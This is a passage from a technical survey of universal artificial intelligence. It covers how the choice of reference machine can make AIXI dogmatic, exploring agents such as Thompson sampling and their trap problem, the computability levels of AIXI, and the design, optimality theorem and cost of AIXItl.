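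This result holds for an agent whose mixture contains only ergodic Markov decision processes, so someone has to know in advance that the world is one. It doesn't carry over to AIXI, whose mixture covers all computable environments, including those with permanent hells.

### The search for natural machines

Several participants in the forum discussion suspect that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine by accident. One suggests that using an ordinary language such as C++, without adding anything odd, should avoid the problem, but admits that nobody knows this. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors should count as unnatural, but they have no general test that would exclude such machines.

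One candidate is the length of the interpreters between machines. Rathmanner and Hutter require a short interpreter for the reference machine on an agreed machine, and one could also require a short interpreter in the other direction. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds on both lengths for their own machines. In the table, U is the ordinary machine and K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U interprets itself.

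| Unnatural machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

For a lifetime of a million steps, the indifference machine may need a million extra bits to run ordinary programs, so a limit on translator length could exclude it. The dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits for ε = 0.01. Each further bit halves the value at which AIXI abandons π, so with 20 bits, AIXI keeps to π as long as it expects π to earn more than about a millionth of the maximum. The translator in the other direction is also short when π is a simple policy, such as doing nothing. A limit loose enough to allow the hundreds of bits that Kolmogorov expected between reasonable machines would therefore allow the dogmatic machine too. The test is circular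 as well, because it needs a reference machine from which to measure.

Müller tried to do without a reference machine by letting universal machines emulate one another at random, but the attempt failed. At each step of this random walk, a random bit goes into the current machine, and the walk moves to the universal machine that the current one emulates on the rest of its input. Müller hoped the walk would seldom reach unnatural machines, because ordinary machines need long inputs to emulate them.

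But Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines, each of which emulates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1. A walk that enters the chain may never leave it, so the share of time it spends at each machine doesn't settle into a usable distribution in the long run. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus that makes slightly modified copies of itself.

Smaller sets of machines can have a stable distribution, but swapping the 0s and 1s in the outputs turns any such set into another that qualifies just as well. Müller interprets this swap as renaming what the strings describe, and argues that no method can remove this freedom.

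Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because someone still has to choose the weights. Young (2026) calls these weights a hyperprior and proves, in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, that a weighted average of all universal mixtures is itself a universal mixture and that every universal mixture can arise this way. The theorem concerns prediction, but Young notes that it is closely related to the lemma Leike and Hutter used to show that their dogmatic mixture is universal. The theorem also helps narrow down which machines could count as natural. If some class of machines is especially good for learning, it can't be one that allows arbitrary weights.

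Recent accounts of AIXI are more favourable to its prior. Genewein and colleagues write that the universal prior is not arbitrary, because algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. This supports giving shorter programs more weight, but the dogmatic prior also does that, on its own reference machine. Wyeth and Hutter, who call AIXI nearly parameter-free, grant that objective guarantees of optimality or convergence are hard to prove for agents this general. The reference machine is one of the few parameters left, and the choice of machine alone can determine what AIXI does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates Leike and Hutter's result and suggests correcting how AIXI explores.

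### Making the agent explore

This repair is meant to achieve asymptotic optimality, which means that in every computable environment, the gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value shrinks to zero over time, whatever reference machine the agent started with.

AIXI doesn't meet this standard on any machine, natural or not. Laurent Orseau proved this, and Leike gives a version of the proof. In one environment, action β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step, while action α leads to a period without reward that lasts nearly the whole horizon. AIXI may try α a few times, but at some point it stops for good. A second environment is identical up to that point, but afterwards α leads to the full reward of 1. AIXI's history is the same in both environments, so it keeps choosing β and loses half of the available value forever. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect" because the agent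 decides that its present strategy is good enough and that more exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up.

To be asymptotically optimal, an agent has to keep exploring forever, because a path that was closed yesterday may be open today. Each attempt also has to last for an entire effective horizon, or the agent might turn back just before the reward. Several agents do this:

- **BayesExp**, which Tor Lattimore designed, normally acts as AIXI would. When the information it expects to gain from exploring exceeds a threshold, it explores for a full horizon. Its average gap shrinks to zero if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.
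- **Optimistic agents**, which Sunehag and Hutter studied, act as if the most favourable environment that is still plausible were the true one. A threat has little effect on them while some plausible environment promises more.
- **Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random according to the current weights and follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon. Then it draws again. Leike proved that its expected gap shrinks to zero under any discount.

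Thompson sampling can overcome a dogmatic prior by exploring. With ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary mixture instead of ν. If the best policy for the drawn environment departs from π, the agent does too, and the first reward it then receives rules out ν. AIXI weighs the same 1% chance against the threat every time and always follows π.

Leike gives an informal argument for why this works in general. Some of the environments the agent might draw predict higher rewards than it can get in the true environment. When the agent acts on one of these, it gets less reward than predicted, and that environment loses weight. Other environments predict rewards that are too low, and acting on them may teach the agent nothing. But whenever the agent draws an environment close to the true one, it gets more reward than the pessimistic environments predicted, and those environments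 lose weight.

This exploration can be wasteful. In one of Leike's examples, a slot machine has 101 arms. The first is known to pay 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. Over 100 steps, an agent that maximises expected reward stays with the first arm and earns 1 point less than it would by always pulling the best arm. An agent that uses Thompson sampling searches for the best arm and earns about 50 points less.

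The strongest form of asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself, not just its average or expected size, to vanish with certainty. The 2015 paper called this impossible. Leike's thesis narrowed the claim to policies that never choose at random, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) then presented an agent, Inq, that achieves it in all computable environments. Inq is more likely to begin a period of exploration when it expects to learn more from it. The proof requires a bounded horizon, and the paper left open whether any agent with an unbounded horizon could do the same.

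A participant in the forum discussion proposes a learning phase in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try many actions, so that the data refute its bad beliefs. In support of this idea, Leike proves that an agent like AIXI learns to act optimally on a history produced by a policy that explores thoroughly enough. But how long the phase must last depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know. Some beliefs also can't be corrected by any safe learning phase. Another participant gives the extreme example of a prior that puts a large weight on a world exactly like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun.

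### Traps

An asymptotically optimal agent has no reason to avoid traps. Once it is in a state where no action earns any reward, all actions are equally good, so it gets the best value still achievable. It even has to enter traps, because any of them might contain a reward it hasn't seen. Leike uses a formulation suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord, that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. BayesExp will explore even when it estimates that the result is very likely to be extremely bad.

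*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes impossible to bring about. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which the paper counts as incapacitated. The theorem assumes that the environment never settles into giving nearly maximal reward forever, because an agent that recognised this could stop exploring. The conclusion holds without this assumption for all the asymptotically optimal agents that existed at the time.

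Exploration is safer where the agent can undo its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if an agent that has acted badly can switch to the best policy and regain nearly all of the value, with the remaining loss shrinking over time. In such environments, and with a suitable discount, the gap in average reward per step between Thompson sampling and the best policy falls to zero. Hutter's pair of environments with swapped rewards shows that no agent can guarantee this in general. Even in recoverable environments, the guarantee holds only in the limit, so an agent can waste any finite number of steps without violating it.

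One argument in the forum discussion is that no fixed rate of exploration can replace a good prior. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the data so far, and the only experiment that could separate them will destroy the universe if the first theory is true. An agent that must explore will eventually run the experiment, while an agent with a dogmatic prior may refuse even if the first theory is absurd. Whether to run it depends on how probable the first theory is. Since the data don't distinguish between the theories, that probability must come from the prior, which depends on the choice of reference machine.

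## Why AIXI cannot be computed, and what can be approximated

To choose an action, AIXI needs the total weight of the programs that fit its history, but some programs run forever without showing whether they fit. It must then pick the action with the highest value, which requires comparing numbers that no program can compute exactly. This second obstacle is separate from the first, because an agent that knew its environment would not need the weights but could still be unable to tell which action has the highest value.

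### Weights that can only rise

A program can approximate M(x), the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string x, only from below. A predictor needs the ratio of M(x1) to M(x), which can rise or fall as the estimates of both rise. Suppose the programs that have printed x so far weigh 0.010 in total, and those that went on to print 1 weigh 0.008. The estimated probability that the next bit is 1 is then 80%. If a slower program with a weight of 0.006 later prints x followed by 0, the estimate drops to 0.008/0.016, or 50%. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approach the next-bit probabilities steadily from one side.

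They also give a short proof that M is uncomputable. If a program could compute M, another program could use it to print a sequence with a 0 wherever M gives 1 a probability above one half, and a 1 everywhere else. The probability M assigns to the sequence would then at least halve with every bit and approach zero. But the program that prints the sequence has a fixed length, and therefore a fixed positive weight in M, and the probability can't fall below that weight.

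### Machines with a halting oracle

Mathematicians rank uncomputable problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program eventually stops. A computer with this device could solve the halting problem for ordinary programs, but not for programs that use the oracle themselves. Those would need a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle would need a stronger one still, and so on. This ladder is the arithmetical hierarchy. Its first three levels are:

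- **Δ₁**: an ordinary program can solve the problem.
- **Δ₂**: a program with a halting oracle can solve it.
- **Δ₃**: a program can solve it with an oracle that answers halting questions about Δ₂ programs.

Δ₂ can be described without an oracle as the set of limit computable problems, those for which an ordinary program can output a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. To check whether the current guess is final, one can write a program that searches for a later change of guess and stops if it finds one, then use the oracle to determine whether that program stops. If it doesn't, the guess is final.

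Without the oracle, there is no general way to tell which guess is final. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes limit computation as an anytime algorithm: one can interrupt it at any time and get a preliminary answer, which will be good if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. No computable formula can give the required running time. If one could, an ordinary program could run for that long and then give the right answer, and the problem would be in Δ₁ after all.

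Solomonoff's next-bit probabilities are in Δ₂. For agents, Leike and Hutter distinguish between finding the best action exactly and being epsilon-optimal, which means always achieving a value within a chosen margin ε of the best achievable.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Epsilon-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |

Each entry is a level at which the problem is known to be solvable. Moving from a known environment to AIXI's mixture raises the level by one, and so does requiring the exact optimum.

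### A copy of AIXI inside the environment

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI with an infinite horizon is uncomputable for every reference machine. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, a computable environment could contain a copy of that program. This environment could give a reward of 0 for as long as the agent does what the copy does, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent does anything else.

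AIXI would earn no reward in this environment. Its predictions converge for the actions it actually takes, so it would come to expect almost no reward from continuing with its current policy. But the environment has a fixed positive weight in the mixture, say one in a million, and no percept ever lowers that weight, so AIXI always expects a reward of at least a millionth from doing something else. Once it expects less than that from its current policy, it must change policy, and then the copy has failed to compute AIXI's actions.

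Settling for an epsilon-optimal action doesn't always make the agent computable. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) and the later paper both construct a reference machine on which some observations each stand for a program n. After such an observation, action A gives a reward of 1/2 forever. Action B gives 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the interaction eventually ends without further reward. The better action's value is higher by at least 1/8, so an agent with an epsilon of 1/9 must always choose it, and so solves the halting problem.

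The correct choice is still limit computable. A program can simulate program n, guess A while program n is running, and switch to B if it stops. The guess changes at most once and ends up right. But an agent that has to act after a billion steps of simulation will choose A if program n is still running, which is wrong if program n stops later.

### Exact ties and near-ties

Suppose action L is worth 0.6 and action R is worth 0.5. A program's estimates of these values may cross many times, but once both stay within 0.04 of the truth, L stays ahead and the program's guess about which action is better is final. If both actions are worth exactly 0.5, the estimates may keep crossing and the guess may never settle. If the gap is one part in a billion, the guess settles eventually, but until then nothing distinguishes this case from an exact tie.

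When two actions tie, a policy still has to choose one. Hutter's suggestion of taking the first in dictionary order only works if the agent can detect the tie, and a halting oracle isn't enough for that. With a halting oracle, a program can compute both values to any number of digits, but two numbers that agree for a million digits may differ in the next one. Ruling out a difference at every digit takes the stronger oracle, which is why exact optimality requires an extra level.

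Leike and Hutter construct an environment in which the gap in value between two actions can be arbitrarily small. In an environment like theirs, an observation specifies a program n, and there is a hidden number i, which is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. Action B gives a reward of 1 forever. Action A gives the same reward if program n stops on input i, and nothing if it doesn't. The actions are equally good only if program n stops on every input. If it runs forever only on input 100, B is better by 2^(−101), or about 4 × 10^(−31).

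If ties go to A, the optimal action reveals whether program n stops on every input. A single halting oracle cannot answer that question, so this optimal policy is not limit computable. But an agent that always chose B would also act optimally here without computing anything, so all the difficulty comes from following the tie rule.

A program can avoid this problem by keeping its current guess unless the estimate for another action is higher by more than a margin, say 0.01. If both actions are worth 0.5, once the estimates are within 0.004 of the truth, they can't differ by more than 0.008, so the guess stops changing. At worst, the program settles on an action worth about 0.01 less than the best one. These losses add up over many steps, so the margin for a single action has to be smaller than the ε allowed for the whole policy. Leike and Hutter round the values to a grid instead, and prove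 that for any ε above zero, some limit-computable policy is ε-optimal for AIXI.

The margin can also shrink over time at any computable rate, so that the agent's value approaches the optimum. Leike and Hutter use shrinking margins to obtain a limit-computable version of the exploring agent BayesExp, whose average gap to the best achievable value still shrinks to zero.

### How far the negative result reaches

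Hutter claimed early on that some algorithm always converges to AIXI's action. He called this "asymptotic computability" and thought the convergence too slow to be of direct use. For a finite horizon, the claim is correct whenever one action is strictly better than the rest. When actions tie for best, however, the algorithm's guesses may never converge, which Hutter overlooked.

Leike and Hutter state in the abstracts of both papers on AIXI's computability that AIXI is not limit computable (Δ₂), but their theorems are narrower. They built the environment with the hidden number for the purpose, and it is not AIXI's universal mixture. For AIXI itself, with value defined as expected reward, they prove that it is in Δ₃ and that no program can compute it. This leaves open whether AIXI is in Δ₂ on some machines. The answer depends largely on how often AIXI faces an exact tie. If ties happened only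 finitely many times, a program could store the right choices for those histories and use its ordinary guesses everywhere else.

They do have a proof for the universal mixture under Hutter's older definition of value for an infinite horizon, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action B gives 0.01 followed by zeros forever. A is worth nothing under the older definition, so the agent chooses B. Leike and Hutter point out that such an agent doesn't maximise expected reward.

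The older definition is also harder to approximate. It counts rewards only from endless futures, so a future's rewards are all discarded if it turns out to end, and no finite simulation can show that a future is endless. On a suitable reference machine, even an epsilon-optimal agent of this kind is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter therefore recommend the definition that counts every reward when it arrives, because looking further ahead can then only add to the total. The difficulty doesn't arise with a fixed last step m, as in the one-line formula.

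Prediction has the same problem. Leike and Hutter consider a version of Solomonoff's mixture that leaves out every program that eventually stops printing. On some machines, leaving these programs out makes the mixture impossible to compute even in the limit.

In their view, any ideal of a perfect agent has to be limit computable, since otherwise it couldn't guide practical research. Epsilon-optimal AIXI meets this requirement, but the requirement is weak for an agent that has to act. Whatever deadline its designers set, the agent acts on its current guess, and limit computability guarantees nothing about that guess.

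### Storing the first k actions

A lookup table is a much simpler way to get close to AIXI's score with a computable policy. Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy and any margin above zero, some computable policy has a Legg-Hutter score within that margin of the original policy's score. The computable policy stores a table of what the original does in the first k steps, then repeats one arbitrary action. The two policies earn the same expected reward for k steps, so their values differ by at most the share of the total discount that falls after step k, which is γ^k for a discount factor of γ.

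Take a discount of 0.9 and a margin of 0.01. Since 0.9^43 is about 0.0108 and 0.9^44 is about 0.0097, the table has to cover 44 steps. Suppose there are four possible percepts. The policy's own earlier actions follow from the table, so it needs one entry for each sequence of percepts that could come before a step:

$$1 + 4 + 4^2 + \cdots + 4^{43} = \frac{4^{44}-1}{3} \approx 1.03 \times 10^{26}.$$

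With two actions, each entry takes one bit, and the table takes up about 13 trillion terabytes. At a discount of 0.99, the table has to cover 459 steps and needs more than 10^275 entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

No single program can fill in the correct table for every k, which is a bigger difficulty than the table's size. The theorem guarantees that a nearly perfect computable policy exists but gives no method for finding it.

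### Neth's dilemma

Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* raises a problem for computable approximations even when the task is only to predict. Defenders of Solomonoff prediction respond to worries about the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, and to worries about incomputability by saying that computable approximations are good enough. Neth argues that they can't rely on both replies.

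Universal predictors converge because each gives positive probability to everything the others do. Computable predictors don't have this property. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable predictor gives probability zero to some computable sequence. His proof uses the same kind of sequence as Leike and Hutter's proof that M is uncomputable, one that always differs from the predictor's forecast. The sequence doesn't lead to a contradiction for a computable predictor, which never learns it.

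Different approximations can have different blind spots. Suppose predictor P has the blind spot D, while predictor Q gives D a starting probability of 10%. If the data follow D, Q becomes almost certain of each next bit, but P never gives the correct bit more than a 50% chance, so the two never agree. Neth also cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that Q must give a positive probability to the possibility that the two predictors will move towards complete disagreement as they see the same data.

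One could accept only approximations that rule out the same computable sequences in advance, but Solomonoff prediction was meant to learn every computable pattern. One could also reply that a person's real beliefs are the uncomputable ones, and the approximations are only tools for calculating them. Neth doubts that any physical agent can hold uncomputable beliefs.

Two sensible approximations may agree about ordinary data, but the argument shows that nothing guarantees they will. The argument also applies to limit computation with a deadline, because a predictor that gives its best guess after a set number of steps is an ordinary computable predictor. The convergence reply was already weak for an agent, since a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI from ever seeing the data that would correct it.

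### A world with an equal in it

AIXI's mixture contains only environments that a program can simulate, or whose probabilities a program can approach from below. No program computes AIXI, so the mixture does not include an environment that contains a second AIXI. If two AIXIs play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, each models the other as a process that some program could produce, although neither is. They can still make predictions, because every finite run of moves fits some program. But the theorem that AIXI's predictions converge does not cover this game, because it assumes that the true environment is in the mixture.

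Enlarging the class of environments doesn't solve this. If an agent averaged over everything that a machine with a halting oracle can compute, the argument about the copy inside the environment would apply again, and the agent would be too complex to belong to the enlarged class.

The 2025 paper *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* changes the agent instead. AIXI predicts percepts and treats its own actions as free choices made outside the environment. The paper's agents also predict their own actions, so they learn about themselves as part of the world. In this idealised setting, agents of the same kind can form consistent predictions of one another.

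## AIXItl: the version with limits on time and program length

Hutter published AIXI together with AIXItl, a version that always computes each action in a limited time. AIXItl has two main settings, a maximum program length of l bits and a maximum running time of t steps per action. Hutter designed it to do at least as well as any agent program within those limits.

The design relies on an assumption that AI researchers make anyway, that some program on an ordinary computer can act intelligently in a reasonable time. The designer doesn't need to know which program it is. If it has at most l bits, it is one of about 2^l candidates, and a computer can in principle run them all. Hutter compares this to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is telling which program has proposed the best action.

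### Limits on agents, not environments

Hutter first tried a more obvious approach, which keeps AIXI's formula but includes only environment programs that are short and fast. The agent still has to look ahead through every sequence of actions and percepts, and averaging over the environments makes this about 2^l times slower than it would be in a single known environment. Despite this extra computation, the agent outperforms only agents that plan by the same exhaustive look-ahead, and such agents play chess very poorly when limited to a reasonable time.

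AIXItl therefore searches through agent programs, which may use any shortcut that fits within the limits. In the final algorithm, only these programs have limits. AIXItl judges them by their expected reward under the full universal mixture, which contains environments of every length. Descriptions of AIXItl often wrongly put the limits on the environment. Eliezer Yudkowsky's wiki entry on the Alignment Forum describes an AIXI that considers only short, fast hypotheses, and *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) also limits the environment. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions that Hutter considered limits of both kinds.

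### Why the programs need proofs

No program can compute that expected reward exactly, so Hutter has each candidate output an action and a claimed reward at every step. The claimed reward estimates how much reward the program would collect up to the horizon if it stayed in control. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claimed reward.

Selecting the program with the highest claimed value would fail at once without a check on the claims. Suppose one program has a true value of 0.7 and a claimed value of 0.6, while another has a true value of 0.2 and a claimed value of a million. The second would be selected at every step, and among 2^l candidates some will always print enormous numbers.

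Hutter therefore admits only programs whose claims are never too high. A program p is a valid approximation, written VA(p), if at every step k and after every history,

$$w_k^p \le V_{\xi}^{p}(\text{history}),$$

where w is the claimed reward and V is p's true expected reward under the universal mixture ξ. A claim may be too low. It must hold even after histories that p would not have produced, since other programs may have chosen the earlier actions.

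Checking every history one by one would never finish, so Hutter requires a proof of VA(p) in a fixed formal system. Such proofs exist because the expected reward is semicomputable. For example, a candidate can run the environment programs for a million steps and output the total weighted reward found by then as its estimate. If rewards are never negative, this estimate cannot exceed the true expected reward.

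An agent program can also reach a high claim by reasoning. Hutter gives the example of a short, slow program that computes the digits of π and a longer, fast one. If the agent program has a proof that the two are equivalent, it can count the slow program's weight without running it.

Any program can enter the contest by always claiming 0, which is trivially valid. To win, it has to justify a higher number.

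### The algorithm

A third setting, l_P, is the length in bits of the proofs that AIXItl examines. AIXItl does the first three steps only once:

1. List all strings of l_P bits and treat each one as a possible proof. Keep every program for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
2. Discard the programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has not printed its action and claim after t steps, stop it, set its claim to 0 and give it an arbitrary action.

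It then repeats the following cycle:

4. Run every remaining program on the history so far. Each program keeps its working memory from one cycle to the next, so it doesn't have to start over.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and return to step 4.

Here is how AIXItl would treat four programs that all meet the length and time limits:

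| Program | True value | Claim | Proof of validity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | Short enough | Stays in, but B has a higher claim |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | Short enough | AIXItl takes its action |
| C | 0.2 | 1,000,000 | None, because the claim is false | Out at step 1 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.7 | Exists, but is longer than l_P | Out at step 1 |

AIXItl picks the third-best of the four programs. A and D are better, but A can't justify a high claim and D needs too long a proof.

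### What the optimality theorem compares

Hutter calls a program p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if p's claimed reward is at least as high as that of p′ at every step and after every history. The theorem then states:

*Let p be any program of at most l bits that takes at most t steps per cycle and for which a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits exists. Then AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than p.*

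The proof is immediate. AIXItl adopts the highest claim in the pool, and p is in the pool.

The theorem compares programs by the rewards they claim rather than the rewards they earn. If A and B made the same claims after every history, AIXItl would count as more intelligent than A, even though A would earn 0.9 and B only 0.5.

A claim doesn't even guarantee AIXItl's own reward, because it covers only the case where the program that made it stays in control. Suppose program A has a plan that earns nothing for two steps and 0.9 on the third. At step 1, A claims 0.9 and AIXItl follows A. At step 2, A claims 0, which is valid because claims may be too low. Program B claims 0.1 for a small immediate reward, so AIXItl switches to B and earns 0.1 instead of 0.9, even though every claim was valid and the theorem still holds.

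Hutter's informal summary goes further, saying roughly that if a computable solution to some or all AI problems exists, AIXItl is such a solution. Hutter adds that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, within the same time apart from a very large constant factor. The theorem supports this only for programs that can justify high claims within the time limit, and only if switching control between programs does no harm.

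The claims also depend on the reference machine, because they are about expected reward under the universal mixture. In the earlier example of a dogmatic prior, the expected reward for departing from the favoured policy was at most about 1% of the maximum. No valid program could claim more than that for departing, even if the actual reward would be much higher.

As l, t and l_P all increase, the highest provable claim approaches the value of the best possible policy. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". The qualification is needed because of exact ties, which Leike and Hutter later pointed out.

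### What it costs

The table shows how Hutter's three resource requirements grow, with a worked example for l = 100, t = 10^9 and l_P = 1,000. The figures leave out constant factors.

| Cost | Grows in proportion to | Worked case |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | log(l · t · l_P) | About 47 bits, plus a fixed part |
| Setup, once | l_P² · 2^(l_P) | About 10^307 steps |
| Time for each action | 2^l · t | About 10^39 steps |

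A 100-bit program is about as long as 13 characters of plain text. To choose one action by running every such program for a billion steps, a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. To act once a second, the same machine could only run programs of up to about 30 bits, or fewer than four characters. Doubling its speed would allow one more bit.

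The setup takes far longer, about 3 × 10^281 years, because there are 2^1000 strings to check and checking a proof takes time proportional to the square of its length. A thousand bits is also very short for a proof about a program's behaviour after every possible history. Hutter concedes that the setup will typically take much longer than all the later cycles together, because a proof about a program is usually far longer than the program.

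AIXItl's own code is tiny by comparison, because it has to contain only the three limits, a proof checker and a simulator, and none of the programs it searches through. AIXItl keeps AIXI's shortness and generality but needs a lot of computing time. Unlike AIXI, it has a program length as well as a definition length, although a lower bound on the complexity of computable general predictors limits how short such a program can be.

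Hutter uses encryption to explain why AIXItl needs so much computing time. In the RSA system, anyone who knows two secret prime numbers can decrypt a message quickly, but the public key reveals only their product. AIXI needs very little data to learn decryption, because a program that searches for the primes is short and AIXI ignores running time. No practical time limit would be long enough for AIXItl to find the primes, though in theory it could find them once and for all during a long enough setup.

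### Limitations other than time

Hutter lists three more weaknesses:

- **Good actions without justification.** A program may choose well but need an unreasonably long time to show how much reward its choice will bring. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs can choose well without any kind of justification, but concedes that it may not translate into a usable estimate of reward.
- **Validity without a short proof.** A program's claims may all be valid although the formal system can't prove it, or can prove it only in more than l_P bits.
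- **Interrupted strategies.** A program that takes over has to continue from a situation that another program created. Hutter compares this to finishing someone else's chess game, which is usually very difficult. Changing players between games does no harm, so the problem is smaller where tasks divide into separate episodes.

Hutter also compares AIXItl to human thinking. People consider several reactions, estimate the consequences of each as well as they can in the time available, and choose the best. AIXItl does this with rigorous proofs and blind search, which Hutter thinks makes it inferior "only" in computation time, not in the quality of its outputs. But unlike AIXItl, a person can act on a good estimate without a proof.

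### Levin search and the fastest algorithm

The factor 2^l predates AIXItl and appears in a search method that Leonid Levin described in 1973 for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and stops at the first answer that passes the check. If a 20-bit program could find and check the answer in one second, Levin search would need at most about 2^20 seconds, or 12 days. It needs no proofs because multiplying the factors shows whether they are right, whereas an agent has no such quick test for whether an action is the best one.

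Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, replaced most of this factor with a one-time cost. The method starts from any correct program for a problem, however slow, and does three things at once:

- With 10% of its time, it goes through all possible proofs, looking for programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit.
- With another 10%, it works out those time limits for the input at hand.
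- With the remaining 80%, it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far.

If t_p(x) is the provable time limit of some program p on input x, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where the middle term covers the work of computing the time limit. The constants d_p and c_p don't depend on the input. For example, the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ steps, while a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes a number proportional to n^2.81. Given only the standard method, Hutter's algorithm would find Strassen's, or anything faster with a proof, and on large enough matrices it would take at most about five times as long. But c_p grows as 2 to the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, Hutter's bound on c_p is above 10^300 steps, so no matrix that anyone could store would be large enough.

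The same paper proves that one program can be both nearly the shortest that provably computes a function and, for large inputs, nearly the fastest. Beyond the factor of five, a longer program saves at most a fixed number of steps, though that number can be larger than any computer could ever perform. Hutter says the same approach can remove the factor 2^l from AIXItl, but adds an even larger constant.

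*A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) presents a simpler proof search and derives a running time without the large constant. The derivation assumes that the search ends within the fast program's own time limit. But the search doesn't try a proof of 1,000 bits until its step limit reaches 2^1000, so the running time is still exponential in the length of the proof.

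Chedid also recalls a more promising idea that Solomonoff proposed in 1985. A machine that stores its earlier solutions can build new programs out of references to them. If a 100-bit program consists of three parts that the machine has already stored, and each reference takes 10 bits, the search factor falls from 2^100 to 2^30.

### Attempts to run or improve AIXItl

In December 2000 Hutter noted that researchers had applied Levin search successfully despite its factor of 2^l, and suggested that AIXItl might also work in toy environments such as prisoner's dilemma games. Nobody seems to have published a run of AIXItl in such an environment. Hutter called AIXItl a first step and proposed speeding it up with heuristic search, genetic algorithms or better theorem provers, but admitted that this seemed only to move the AI problem to a different level.

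Practical work has avoided AIXItl's search for proofs. MC-AIXI-CTW, which runs on a workstation, instead uses context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search. The textbook by Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) approximates AIXI with the same two methods. The 2017 survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* supplied open-source code for experiments with other agents related to AIXI.

Katayama's alternative, UCAI, limits the environments to those that can be described in a programming language in which every program is certain to stop. This avoids the halting problem without limiting the programs' length or running time. There are still infinitely many programs, but the total weight of those beyond a given length shrinks towards zero as that length increases. If action L leads action R by 0.05, and all the programs not yet examined could change the difference by at most 0.01, the agent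 can choose L without running them.

An exact tie would make this comparison run forever. Katayama therefore reduces each program's weight by a tiny random amount, at most about one part in 10^19 at the suggested setting, so that ties almost never occur. With this change, an ordinary program can compute UCAI's action with probability 1.

UCAI leaves out environments that the chosen language can't express. Katayama argues that this matters little, because an environment can still imitate any Turing machine by running one step of the machine per interaction. Katayama claims that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl in the range of environments it can handle, but the comparison is with a version of AIXItl that limits environments. Katayama proves nothing about how UCAI would do against Hutter's pool of agent programs and reports no experiments. UCAI has to simulate its environments many times at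 each step, with no fixed bound on how long this takes. If there is a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions still tied at the precision reached so far.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends a different starting point, reflective AIXI. This agent uses an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use the same oracle, so its environment can contain agents like itself. A randomised program can approximate it with steadily improving guesses, which the paper considers a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. But the model still puts no bound on computation, which the paper calls a serious limitation.

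AIXItl has such a bound but no way to decide which computations are worth doing. *From Grind to Grasp* counts selecting computations and storing their results as part of an agent's work, and notes that a stored result can make a task feasible on the same budget. The programs inside AIXItl can store results, since each keeps its memory between cycles. But the search around them does not learn which programs are useful. In every cycle it runs all the programs that passed the setup, including any that have never claimed more than 0.

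## MC-AIXI-CTW: the version that runs on a workstation

AIXItl tries every program within its limits, so choosing even one action takes far too long. MC-AIXI-CTW gives up most of AIXI's generality so that it can choose each action in seconds on an ordinary computer. Joel Veness and four co-authors, including Hutter, developed it in papers published between 2009 and 2011. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) call it the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

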